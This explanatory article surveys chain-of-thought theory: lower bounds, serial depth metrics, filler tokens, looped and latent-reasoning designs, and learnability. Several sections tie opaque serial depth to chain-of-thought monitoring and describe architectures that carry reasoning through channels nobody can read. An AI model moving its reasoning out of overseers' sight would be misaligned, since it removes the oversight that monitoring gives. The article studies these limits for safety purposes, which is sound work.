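The results so far show that chains of a certain length are sufficient. Proving that no shorter chain would work is harder, and *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), which studies how many tokens chains need, notes that few such lower bounds are known. The strongest ones apply to hard attention.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, prove that a chain for parity must grow in proportion to the number of input bits. They first use Hahn's method of fixing some input bits so that each vector depends on only a limited number of the bits left free. They then go through the chain, fixing the few free bits that each written token depends on.

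Suppose a million-bit input still has 900,000 free bits, and determining each token of the chain requires fixing 500 of them. Fixing 50,000 bits then determines a 100-token chain and the answer, leaving 850,000 bits free. Flipping any one of those changes the parity but not the network's answer, so the network gets some inputs wrong. To avoid these errors, the chain must grow about as fast as the input. The proof doesn't rely on any conjecture about circuit classes.

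For regular languages the result is all or nothing. Either the language is in AC0 and a hard-attention transformer needs no chain, or it isn't and the chain must grow in proportion to the input. Amiri and colleagues also cover three other tasks:

| Task | The chain must grow at least as | A chain that works |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | n | Parity of each longer beginning of the string, about n tokens |
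| Middle digit when multiplying two n-digit binary numbers | n | A method based on the Fourier transform, about n log n tokens |
| Median of n numbers | n | A list of the smaller half |
| Finding a route through one-way streets | Number of streets × log of the number of places | A breadth-first search, of the same length |

Multiplying two 1,024-bit numbers by the usual school method takes about a million steps, while n log n is about 10,000, so a good algorithm can shorten a chain a great deal.

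These results hold for hard attention, but attention that can average solves parity by counting, without a chain. Amiri and colleagues respond that training rarely finds such solutions for long inputs, and they leave open whether another type of attention allows much shorter chains that a network can also learn. Their bounds are for the worst case, so typical inputs may need shorter chains.

Their experiments do suggest that real chains can't shrink much. They trained transformers on parity for strings of up to 500 bits, keeping only every k-th step of the chain, and the networks succeeded when k was about 3 or less. For the median of up to 99 numbers, leaving out every other step made some training runs fail. Two-layer networks learned to multiply binary numbers of up to 16 digits with the n log n chain, but did not generalise without it. Two early reasoning models, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1,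 wrote chains that grew at least in proportion to the input's length on parity and multiplication.

The experiments in *Ceiling of a Task* extend this to later open-weight reasoning models. A task's ceiling is the best accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach on it. The paper proves that any accuracy a model gains above the ceiling depends on the content of its chain, and that no shallow computation could have written that chain, even approximately. Tests on mathematical benchmarks and on word problems, where the model combines a long list of symbols as in the shuffled cups example, agreed with this.

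*Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) gives an exact count of the steps a one-layer network needs for an abstract version of the treasure hunt from the first section. The input is a list of numbers f(1), f(2), ..., f(n), each between 1 and n. The task is to start at position 1, read the number there, go to that position, and so on for t lookups. Writing down each number along the way takes t steps. The paper proves that, when the list is long enough, a one-layer network with hard attention can't use fewer steps, however many attention heads it has.

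The proof for a single head uses an opponent who fills in the list while the network reads it. Each step of the network reveals one entry, and the opponent always makes that entry point to a number that hasn't come up before. After t − 1 steps the trail is still unfinished, so the opponent can choose an ending that differs from the network's answer. Extra heads reveal more entries in parallel, but the next place to look is unknown until the previous one has been read.

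The known result is weaker for soft attention, which real transformers use. Barceló and colleagues cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that a one-layer network with soft attention needs a number of steps proportional to t, for t up to √(n/(dHp)), where d is the length of the vectors, H the number of heads and p the bits of precision. With d = 512, H = 8 and p = 16, this limit is about 4 for an input of a million tokens, so for networks of ordinary size the bound gives almost no information about longer trails.

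### One long chain or many short ones

Writing tokens one after another takes time, so a developer with enough hardware might prefer to generate many short chains at once and take the most common answer. Majority voting can reduce random errors, but it cannot replace steps that have to happen in order. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) made this precise in *Let Me Think!* with a task about graphs, which are sets of points with connections between some of them.

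The model receives a list of connections in random order, a starting point s and two targets, t₁ and t₂, and must say which one of the targets is connected to s. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. If a computer with logarithmic memory can solve problems outside TC0, as most theorists believe, then one chain of polynomial length solves the task, while a majority vote over polynomially many chains of fixed length stays close to 50%. Each short chain is a TC0 computation, and so is the majority vote, so the two combined are still in TC0.

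That theorem covers only chains of constant length. For longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues replace the transformer with a simpler model of computation, in which each step looks up the neighbours of one point. On two separate paths of length L, an algorithm that looks up at most (L − 2)/2 points is right exactly half the time, because the paths it has traced from s and from the targets haven't met. L − 1 lookups are always enough.

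Here a short chain fails because it can't reach the end. Their "bridge" graph is more interesting because even chains longer than the shortest route fail on it. It has d junctions in a row, with two roads from each junction to the next, one of length l and one of length 2l. Nothing at the junction shows which road is shorter, so the algorithm has to guess each time.

With d = 500 and l = 10, the shortest route has 5,000 steps. According to the paper's formulas, any algorithm that asks at most 6,000 questions and explores outwards from s beats a coin flip by at most 0.00003 percentage points. With 12,000 questions, some algorithm is right at least 99.995% of the time. Reaching 67% accuracy by voting would take about 500 billion of the shorter runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with d, which explains the paper's subtitle about one long chain being worth exponentially many short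 ones.

The weak point is the simplified model. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that a transformer with a chain of thought is restricted to questions of this kind. A network with many layers may be able to trace several connections ahead and avoid some bad guesses.

So they also trained four-layer networks, each on one of three kinds of chain: the shortest route, the route found by a depth-first search (which follows one road until it ends and then backs up), or the full record of that search, including dead ends. On graphs with five junctions, the network trained on full searches found a valid route every time. The network trained only on the routes those searches found succeeded in 11.16% of cases, and the one trained on shortest routes never succeeded.

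The shortest-route network's success rate matched that of guessing at random at every junction, which is 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)) for d junctions. That is 1 in 48 for three junctions, where a 50% chance of at least one success takes about 33 attempts, and 1 in 768 for five, where it takes about 530. Each extra junction multiplies the number of attempts by about four, while a full search gets only somewhat longer. The network's training examples gave it no way to recover from a wrong turn.

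Mirtaheri and colleagues took a network trained on found routes for three junctions and used reinforcement learning to train it further on its own attempts that contained a valid route. Four rounds raised its success rate from 21.16% to 92.02% and made its average chain longer, although length was not a training goal.

The same pattern appeared in three open 32-billion-parameter models: Qwen3, s1 and a version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On a small bridge graph, all three did no better than chance without a chain of thought and very well with a long one. Accuracy rose above chance only after roughly a thousand tokens, partly because the models spent many of them describing their plan. With shorter chains, adding more votes barely helped.

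Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so a chain of 12,000 tokens takes about twice as much attention computation as two chains of 6,000. Mirtaheri and colleagues also found diminishing returns from longer chains, with extra samples becoming the better use of computation once a chain was long enough for the task. The exponential advantage of lengthening a chain applies only while the chain is too short, and on a task without long dependencies, even a short chain may be nearly long enough.

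### Problems that need too many tokens

Writing longer chains, or more of them, does not help with problems that need too much total work. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation lets a Turing machine reproduce a chain of t tokens in about (n + t)² steps, so a problem that takes every Turing machine about 2ⁿ steps needs a chain of at least roughly 2^(n/2) tokens. For n = 200 that is about 10³⁰ tokens. A model writing a million tokens per second would need some 40 million billion years, and a million models working in parallel would still need 40 billion years.

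Computer scientists have proved that such problems exist. One example is deciding who wins from a given position in chess on an n × n board. The number of steps required grows exponentially with some power of n, so chains of polynomial length can't solve the problem for every n.

For other hard problems, the barrier is only conjectured. No known method can always determine in polynomial time whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables satisfies it, and if P ≠ NP, none exists. A chain can check a proposed assignment in a number of tokens that grows roughly with the length of the formula. Finding a satisfying assignment can take a long time in the worst case, but ordinary solver programs handle many large formulas that come up in practice.

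The proof about exponential time also depends on using one network for all input lengths. Li and colleagues' theorem allows a different network for each length. The proof doesn't carry over to that setting, because no one has ruled out that polynomial-size circuits could solve problems like n × n chess.

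## How much serial reasoning do models manage without writing it down?

The theorems don't establish how much a particular model, with a fixed number of layers and a prompt of limited length, can work out before it writes anything. Some researchers study this by counting the steps that a network's design allows, and others by making models answer immediately and checking what they get right.

### Counting the steps a design allows

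Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of weights in the network, which rules out lookup tables. They avoid counting layers because a normalisation step could be a layer of its own or part of another, and an attention layer involves more serial steps than a plain matrix multiplication.

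Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the computation from one point that a person can read to the next. In a standard transformer, these points are the input tokens and every token the model writes, so the path starts again at each token, however long the chain of thought.

When a task needs more dependent steps than a transformer can do in one pass, the model has to put some intermediate results into tokens, so developers can expect hard reasoning to show up in readable text. Korbak and colleagues used this argument in 2025 to support monitoring chains of thought as a safety measure, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out to make it precise.

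There is no practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound. The network itself is nearly such a circuit. It only remains to break its long sums into sums of pairs. Take a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

1. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result, which takes 2 steps.
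2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four values by weights (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), which makes 4.
3. The output multiplies four values by weights and adds them up, which takes 3 steps.

The total is 9. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for four Gemma 3 models, and also wrote a program that does it automatically:

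| Model | Depth for T tokens, by hand | Depth at maximum length, by hand | Depth at maximum length, by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Input length matters so little because most layers in these models attend only to recent tokens. In the 1B model, 22 of the 26 layers attend to the last 512 tokens and only four attend to everything. Each of those four needs two more steps when the input doubles. The program's figures are about 28% too high because it misses some shortcuts, such as adding a constant as part of a longer sum instead of afterwards. But the program takes seconds, while calculating by hand can take hours.

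The program also makes it easy to compare designs. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, in each layer, and sends each token through only a few of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set up one with 64 experts per layer, 8 of which process each token, so it uses only about 11 billion of its 91 billion weights for any one token. The program calculates a depth of 4,096 for this model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses all of its roughly 12 billion weights for every token.

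The likely reason is that experts run in parallel, so adding more of them adds weights but almost no serial steps. Summing the results of eight experts takes only three steps. The comparison is rough because the mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, which explains much of the gap. The program also ran the mixture-of-experts model on 512 tokens and Gemma at its maximum of 131,072, but by the formula in the table that difference accounts for only 16 × 8 = 128 steps.

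### NLS depth

What counts as a point that a person can read? Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this partly to judgement. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, or asking whether training pushed the text to resemble human writing. Sheffield and colleagues turn the second idea into a test that a company can apply before it trains anything. They call the result NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A point in the computation counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

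- The model learned to produce human-readable material there, such as text, code or images, in its first stage of training.
- It can output only tokens that got their meaning from that training.
- Its developers haven't changed it to treat the tokens as some other kind of data, such as a code for its internal vectors.

They add that training must not send corrections backwards through the tokens, as it does through the layers within a single pass. Doing so would shape the tokens to be useful to the next pass, regardless of how they looked to a person.

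Under this test, a chain of thought still counts as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a number that depends only on the model's design, its training recipe and how the company runs it. They also recommend measuring how readable the text actually is.

NLS depth also counts steps more generously. One gate can be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and the circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where they did this work, posted an earlier version that calculates the depth of Gemma 3 1B. This is the attention part of a layer that looks at the last 512 tokens:

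1. Computing the queries, keys and values takes 10 steps. Each is a sum of 1,152 products, which would normally need 11, but two 16-bit numbers fit into one 32-bit value, and this saves a step.
2. Matching queries with keys takes 9.
3. Rescaling the scores and taking exponentials takes 2.
4. Averaging the values over 512 tokens takes 10, and dividing by the total takes 1.
5. Combining the results of the attention heads takes 10.
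6. Normalising and adding the result to the vector takes 3.

That makes 45 steps, and the feed-forward part takes 28, so the layer has a depth of 73. The four layers that attend to all 32,768 tokens each have a depth of 79. With 32 steps for choosing the output token, the total is 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for the same network is 4,490. Both figures are valid upper bounds, but they follow different rules, so a depth figure is useful only when compared with others calculated the same way. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest that companies with secret designs report their depth as a multiple of a public model's. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has done something similar, saying that the depth of the company's current models, including GPT-6 Astra, its flagship since September 2026, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

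In open models, NLS depth has grown as roughly the fourth root of the number of active weights, and the usual recipe increases active weights as the square root of training compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, depth grows by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, per year and takes more than three years to double. A model that runs all of its layers twice before each token doubles its depth in one step.

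NLS depth can also overstate how much hidden reasoning a model can do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, has a high NLS depth mainly because each of its 61 layers runs two normalisation routines of about 100 steps each, or about 12,200 steps in total (61 × 2 × 100). Each routine works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't do any hidden reasoning. Redwood Research regards this as a flaw in the definition of NLS depth.

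A model's depth limits how many serial steps it can take without writing them down, but training may leave most of that capacity unused. Finding out how much models use requires testing them.

### Two lookups in one pass

The simplest tests use questions that need two facts in a row, such as "When was Barack Obama's wife born?" The network has to identify the wife before it can look up her date of birth, and it can fail if the layers that store the date come too early. Suppose it stores dates of birth in layers 20 to 25 but works out who the wife is only in layer 30. By then it has passed the layers with the dates. If it writes "Michelle Obama" first, the next pass starts from the first layer with her name as input, so it can look up the date when it reaches layers 20 to 25.

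A correct answer doesn't prove that the model did both lookups, because the question's starting point and answer may have appeared together in its training text. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) therefore excludes questions where this might have happened. One of its examples asks for the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If her name often appeared near "United States" in the training text, a model could answer correctly without using her birth year.

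*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided this problem by training several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B (a small open model from Meta), on invented facts and asking questions that combined two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was a real fact they had already learned. Whether they could do two lookups in one pass therefore depended on how they had learned the facts. Perhaps facts that appear many times in ordinary training are available in more layers than newly learned ones.

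Those models are now old. Researchers have since tested GPT-6 Astra on questions that require up to ten lookups in a row, and it got all 1,000 right without writing anything first. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, got 63%. Ten lookups are few compared with the number of layers in a large network, so this doesn't conflict with the theory, but models can clearly get much better at using their layers.

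### Time horizons without a chain of thought

The lookup test comes from a larger set of benchmarks in *Think Fast*, a 2026 paper in which Gould, Ward and colleagues estimated time horizons for models that must answer immediately. Most of its benchmarks allow only a single token as the answer. GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 3 minutes, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 50 seconds to an hour. Here are some of the results for the two models:

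| Task, answered without a chain of thought | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Up to ten lookups in a row | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Abstract grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle on a grid | 3% | 15% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of about 20 percentage points. The usual way of estimating a time horizon is to fit a curve to success rates on tasks of increasing length. This couldn't give a reliable estimate for Astra because it scored 98% or more on ten benchmarks. The estimate was 2.5 hours, with a confidence interval that started at 13 minutes and had no meaningful upper end.

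The researchers who ran the test then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour. The result depends heavily on that assumption. With three imaginary benchmarks instead of ten, the estimate roughly doubles and the top of the interval rises to almost five hours. If Astra could solve some real tasks of that length, the true figure would be higher still. The safest conclusion is that Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought is longer than GPT-5.5's, probably by several times.

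We shouldn't read 19 minutes as 19 minutes of hidden step-by-step thought. A person who takes that long to solve a math problem spends some of the time recalling methods and trying several ideas, which a network can do in parallel. Astra's weakest results in the table are on Sudoku and KenKen, where each number a person fills in narrows the options for the next. This fits the idea that serial depth is still a limit, although chess puzzles also require looking several moves ahead and Astra did well on them.

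Sheffield and colleagues also point out that a model may do badly on these tests because it didn't try to find the answer before writing. Researchers could train it to try, but the training might teach it an ability it didn't have. That is one reason Sheffield and colleagues prefer to measure depth, although they want developers to run both kinds of test.

### Why filler tokens don't add depth

Models can also gain from meaningless extra tokens. In one experiment on Astra, researchers added a row of numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) after each question and again allowed no chain of thought. Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by 2 percentage points with 10 extra tokens and by 12 with 500, but 1,000 gave no further gain. With 500 tokens, its score on graduate-level science questions rose by about 4 points. The extra tokens lowered its score on one test of strategic reasoning.

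In the grid from the first section, each filler token adds a column that can work on a different part of the problem, but no rows. The longest chain in a 60-layer network is still 60 layers, even with 500 extra columns.

A chain-of-thought token carries the result of one forward pass into the next, which a filler token can't do because it is the same whatever the network has computed.

Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed this use of filler tokens in 2024. In one task, a small transformer had to check up to 364 groups of three numbers (the number of ways to choose three items from 14) for one with the right sum. With only six attention heads, it couldn't check them all at one position, but it learned to spread the checks over a row of dots and then combine the results. The checks don't depend on one another, so the network needs only extra positions. It learned this only from specially designed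 training examples.

The theoretical results are consistent with this. Attention over n tokens compares at most n² pairs, so it is hard to see how an ordinary transformer could do n³ pieces of work at once, as some TC0 circuits do. London and Kanade (2025) proved that with polynomially many filler symbols added to its input, a transformer with soft attention can solve exactly the problems in TC0 if its precision grows as log n, and exactly those in AC0 if its precision is fixed. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) extended this to attention in which the top-scoring positions share the weight, and to vectors of almost any length. Only precision and the number of layers changed what the transformer could do.

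So filler tokens can let a transformer compute everything in TC0 but nothing beyond it. Unless TC0 = NC1, no polynomial number of filler tokens will let a fixed stack of layers track the five cups through arbitrarily many shuffles. But Svete and colleagues prove that a transformer with filler tokens that repeats a block of layers about log n times can solve everything that circuits with majority gates and depth log n can, including the cups problem.

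In practice, filler tokens do increase circuit depth a little, because adding up more numbers takes slightly more steps. By the rule of thumb in the first section, lengthening a 1,000-token input to 1,500 tokens raises the depth of a 60-layer network from 4,500 to 4,560. The extra columns may also let a network finish each step in fewer layers. If a step normally takes six layers and parallel work cuts this to three, a 60-layer network can do 20 steps in a row instead of 10. Filler tokens can therefore help with serial problems, but the number of layers still limits how many steps the network can do in a row.

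### Designs that allow more unwritten steps

All this assumes that text is the only thing that goes from the top of the network back to the bottom. Several other designs change that, and their effect on opaque serial depth is easy to estimate. Suppose one pass has a depth of 4,920, as for the 60-layer network in the first section:

| Design | What the network feeds back | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
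| Standard transformer | The token it has just written | 4,920 |
| Transformer that loops through all its layers 4 times per token | Its vectors, within a single pass | About 20,000 |
| Latent reasoning for 1,000 steps | A vector in place of each token | About 4.9 million |
| Full-bandwidth transformer writing 1,000 tokens | Each token, plus vectors alongside it | About 4.9 million |

Compared with the ceiling of 17,000 for today's open models, looping can change serial depth a little or a lot. A 60-layer model that runs its layers twice has about the same depth as an ordinary 120-layer model, but the developer has to store only one set of weights for the repeated layers.

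The best-known latent-reasoning design is Coconut, published by Hao and colleagues at Meta in 2024. The full-bandwidth transformer, described by Wang and colleagues in 2026, writes ordinary text but passes vectors along with it. Its chain of thought can look normal while part of the reasoning goes through a channel that nobody can read, so Sheffield and colleagues add up its depth over the whole chain.

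Some designs that look recurrent don't have this effect. Mamba carries a hidden state from token to token, but it can compute the same result in parallel with only a modest increase in depth. The same is true of the attention method in Kimi-K3, an open model whose depth is high for its number of layers. Some text diffusion models revise a whole passage many times, but if they pass only the text from one revision to the next, each revision starts from something readable. Google's DiffusionGemma also passes on vectors, so its depth adds up with each revision.

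The evidence at the largest scale is mostly about looping. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI used looped layers in part of Astra, and that in some studies looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning stays readable. Several safety experts in the article worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

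Raschka, who writes about how language models work, explains that looping adds computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and leaves the visible chain of thought in place. Kahn's description of a looped model's text output as only its final answer is therefore too strong. A looped model may need to write fewer intermediate tokens, but so may a larger model of the usual kind.

Looping may be why Astra does so much better without a chain of thought, but OpenAI hasn't published the design, and Astra may also differ from earlier models in size and training. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models, if those were no deeper than GPT-4. They also note that its chain of thought is much harder to monitor than its predecessors', and that the extra depth could be part of the cause.

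There is less evidence for latent reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues compare the depths of the largest open models with those of hypothetical latent-reasoning designs, so the comparison doesn't show that training would teach a model to use such depth.

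## Does the ability to represent a computation mean a model will learn it?

No. An expressivity theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. Li and colleagues set the weights of their two-layer network by hand. Kolaitis and Sengupta survey proofs that transformers using chain of thought can solve every problem in P, and these proofs also construct their networks instead of training them. According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), much of transformer theory concerns expressivity, and only a few results concern learning.

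The P/poly result is even weaker evidence about what a model will learn, since the network it guarantees for 200-bit inputs may have nothing in common with the one for 100-bit inputs. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) contrasts circuits with programs on this point. A program can compute parity with two internal states for a string of any length, but a circuit needs more gates for a longer string, so a learner has more wiring to discover. Real models use the same weights for prompts of every length, which makes them more like programs.

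### Running parity and final parity

For the string 10110, the running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last one is the answer. Each one after the first depends on two earlier tokens, the previous running parity and the next bit of the string. Those two tokens have four possible combinations, and a handful of training examples will contain all of them.

The network also has to learn which two tokens matter. At the last step for a 50-bit string, it can look back at 50 bits and 49 running parities, which gives 4,851 possible pairs. The right pair predicts the next token every time and any other pair only about half the time, so in principle a few dozen examples are enough to identify the right pair.

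Now suppose the training data contain only the 50 bits and the final answer. The answer could be the parity of any subset of the bits, and there are about 10¹⁵ subsets. Even a nearly correct rule does no better than guessing. For example, the parity of the first 49 bits matches the parity of all 50 only when the last bit is 0, which is half the time. Gradient training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, but here the error gives almost no indication of which changes would help.

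*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) studies a version of the problem in which the answer is the parity of an unknown subset of the input bits, such as 32 out of 64. It builds on a 2017 bound on how much the gradient depends on the subset. With unlimited random data, the gradient typically varies from one subset to another by at most 1/√N of its largest possible size, where N is the number of possible subsets. For 32 bits out of 64, N is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸, so this variation is less than a billionth of the maximum. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits and could easily lose it.

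This limit applies to gradient training, and other methods can find the subset easily. Gaussian elimination, the standard way of solving simultaneous equations, needs roughly 64 examples and 64³ (about 260,000) steps because it can combine examples. The proof assumes that the network processes each example separately and learns only from the averaged gradient, which may contain small errors in the worst possible places. Kim and Suzuki's bound is also weaker when the number of examples is limited.

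The same problem becomes easy to learn when the training data include the intermediate steps. Kim and Suzuki arrange the relevant bits in a tree, so that the chain gives the parities of pairs, then of pairs of pairs, and so on up to the answer. They prove that a one-layer transformer can then learn any such parity in a single gradient update, given somewhat more than d² examples for d input bits. The proof uses teacher forcing, so during training the network receives the correct earlier steps as input instead of its own attempts.

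Their experiments used 100,000 examples of 64 bits and four ways of training:

| Training | Result with 32 relevant bits |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | Learned nothing; adding layers didn't help |
| Network generates its own steps, and training corrects each one | Steps improved, but the final answer stayed at chance |
| The same, with a filter that blanks out later steps until the earlier ones work | Solved, one level of the tree at a time |
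| Teacher forcing | Solved |

The second method failed because mistakes in the lower levels left the upper levels nothing useful to learn from.

Transformers can compute parity by using averaging attention to count, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain why they fail to learn it. The small transformers that learned shortcuts for parity had the running parity at every position in their training data. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* describes a 2024 conjecture that a transformer can learn to beat chance on a function only if the number of input tokens that matter stays roughly constant as the input grows. This would explain the results, because a running parity always depends on two tokens, while the final parity depends on all of them.

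### Learning from data that spell out the steps

Malach (2023) extended this beyond parity in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proving that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a dataset from which even a linear next-token predictor will learn it. Such a predictor compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. It can't directly tell whether two bits a and b differ, because no weighted sum separates the two cases. But it can if it first writes one intermediate token, c = a AND b, which is 1 when a + b is at least 2, and then answers 1 when a + b − 2c is at least 1.

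In Malach's general proof, the training data contain the value of every gate in a circuit, with one token per gate. Each gate is easy to learn because the data include its inputs and output. Without those intermediate values, no known efficient method learns all efficiently computable functions, and none exists if standard cryptography is secure.

Malach also showed that shorter chains can be harder to learn. Computing the parity of 64 bits two at a time takes 63 tokens, and to produce the first one the learner has to find the right pair among 2,016. Computing it eight at a time takes only 9 tokens, but the learner then has to find the right group of eight among about 4.4 billion. Handling k bits per token divides the length of the chain by about k, but the computation needed for gradient-like training grows exponentially with k. So a chain that is long enough to carry out a computation may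 still be too short for a model to learn that computation through training.

In one of Malach's experiments, a network without any attention learned to multiply four-digit numbers from examples that spelled out the whole method. It got 96.9% of the products exactly right on pairs of numbers not in its training data, the same as a much larger transformer that other researchers had trained on less detailed steps. The detail in the data probably mattered more than the architecture. Malach acknowledges that such data can be expensive or impossible to obtain.

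### When the chain is hidden

Joshi and colleagues measured how much a learner loses when it sees only questions and final answers. In their model, one fixed function generates every token, as in a transformer, and the last of T tokens is the answer. They gauge how flexible a family of functions is by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the family can assign 0s and 1s in every possible combination.

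| | Chain visible in training | Chain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed, for VC dimension D | About D × log T | About D × T |
| Examples needed, if the family has N functions | About log N | About log N |
| Time to learn simple threshold functions | Polynomial | More than polynomial, under a standard assumption |

The first row comes from a counting argument. If the chain is visible, m training examples with T tokens each provide m × T next-token problems with known answers. If it is hidden, the learner has to allow for about 2ᵀ possible chains of 0s and 1s per example. For a chain of 1,000 tokens, log₂ T is about 10, so hiding the chain can multiply the number of examples needed by about 1,000/10 = 100. Joshi and colleagues prove that, for some families, the number of examples needed when the chain is hidden must grow in proportion to T.

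The second row shows that hiding the chain doesn't always mean a model needs more examples. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has at most 2^(16 billion) settings, so log₂ N is at most 16 billion, however long the chain. Hiding the chain has a larger effect on the computation needed. When the chain is visible, finding the weights of a threshold function is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. Joshi and colleagues show that a method that could always find the weights quickly from final answers alone would also break RSA encryption.

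The proof shows that threshold functions applied repeatedly can imitate any circuit in TC0, and that learning TC0 circuits from inputs and outputs is already hard. TC0 is a class of shallow circuits, and it also limits what a single forward pass can compute. A single pass can therefore already compute functions that efficient training on answers alone can't learn.

They also construct a family of functions that can imitate any Turing machine with a given number of states. The number of examples needed to learn one depends mainly on the length of the program, and hardly on how long it runs. But the learner must see a record of the program's steps, and the theory assumes that a single function in the family produced every chain in the data. Text from the internet doesn't meet either condition.

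Later papers have tightened the result for visible chains. According to *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), another proof from the same year removes the log T factor, so the number of examples no longer depends on the chain's length, even though a single wrong token spoils a chain. That proof introduces another factor, which depends on the family of functions. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) seeks a sharper bound that depends only on how hard the next step is to learn.

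Training on written steps can also help a transformer that will later work without them. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses a method that starts training with chains of thought and gradually removes them. It proves that, in a setting that builds on Kim and Suzuki's, this method can close the gap between what a transformer can express and what it can learn.

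### From scratchpads to o1 and R1

The history of language models supports the distinction between expressivity and learnability. The theorems about P apply to a model's architecture whether or not anyone has trained it to write intermediate steps. In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained language models to use a "scratchpad" for intermediate calculations. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues got longer reasoning from large models by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, and Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that asking a model to think step by step often helped.

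But these models mostly wrote short chains. Long chains in which a model tries an approach, detects a mistake and starts again became common only after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. These newer models were trained differently but generated text in the same basic way.

OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, so R1 is the better-documented case. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero. It started from a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and skipped the usual training on human-written demonstrations. Simple rules set the reward by checking the response's format and whether the final answer matched the reference answer or the code ran correctly, without grading the reasoning.

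R1-Zero learned to reason at length, but its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with several thousand examples of readable reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, further training on selected responses and a second stage of reinforcement learning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

The history is not a controlled experiment, because base models also improved a lot between 2021 and 2024. The idea of rewarding successful chains is older than o1. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, a method that trains a model on those of its own chains that reach the right answer. The idea may have needed better base models to work well.

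### How the reward makes chains longer

DeepSeek's method, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times. If 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. Each right answer scores 0.75 above the average, so training makes all the tokens in its chain more likely. Each wrong answer scores 0.25 below, so its tokens become less likely. The model is effectively trained on its own output, and the chains it learns to imitate depend on the rule used to check answers.

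Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) show why this can favour long chains in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. They trained transformers on strings of 50 bits, with the running parities written before the answer in 25% of the examples and only the answer given in the rest. After about 12.8 million examples, the networks still did no better than chance when they always chose the most likely token.

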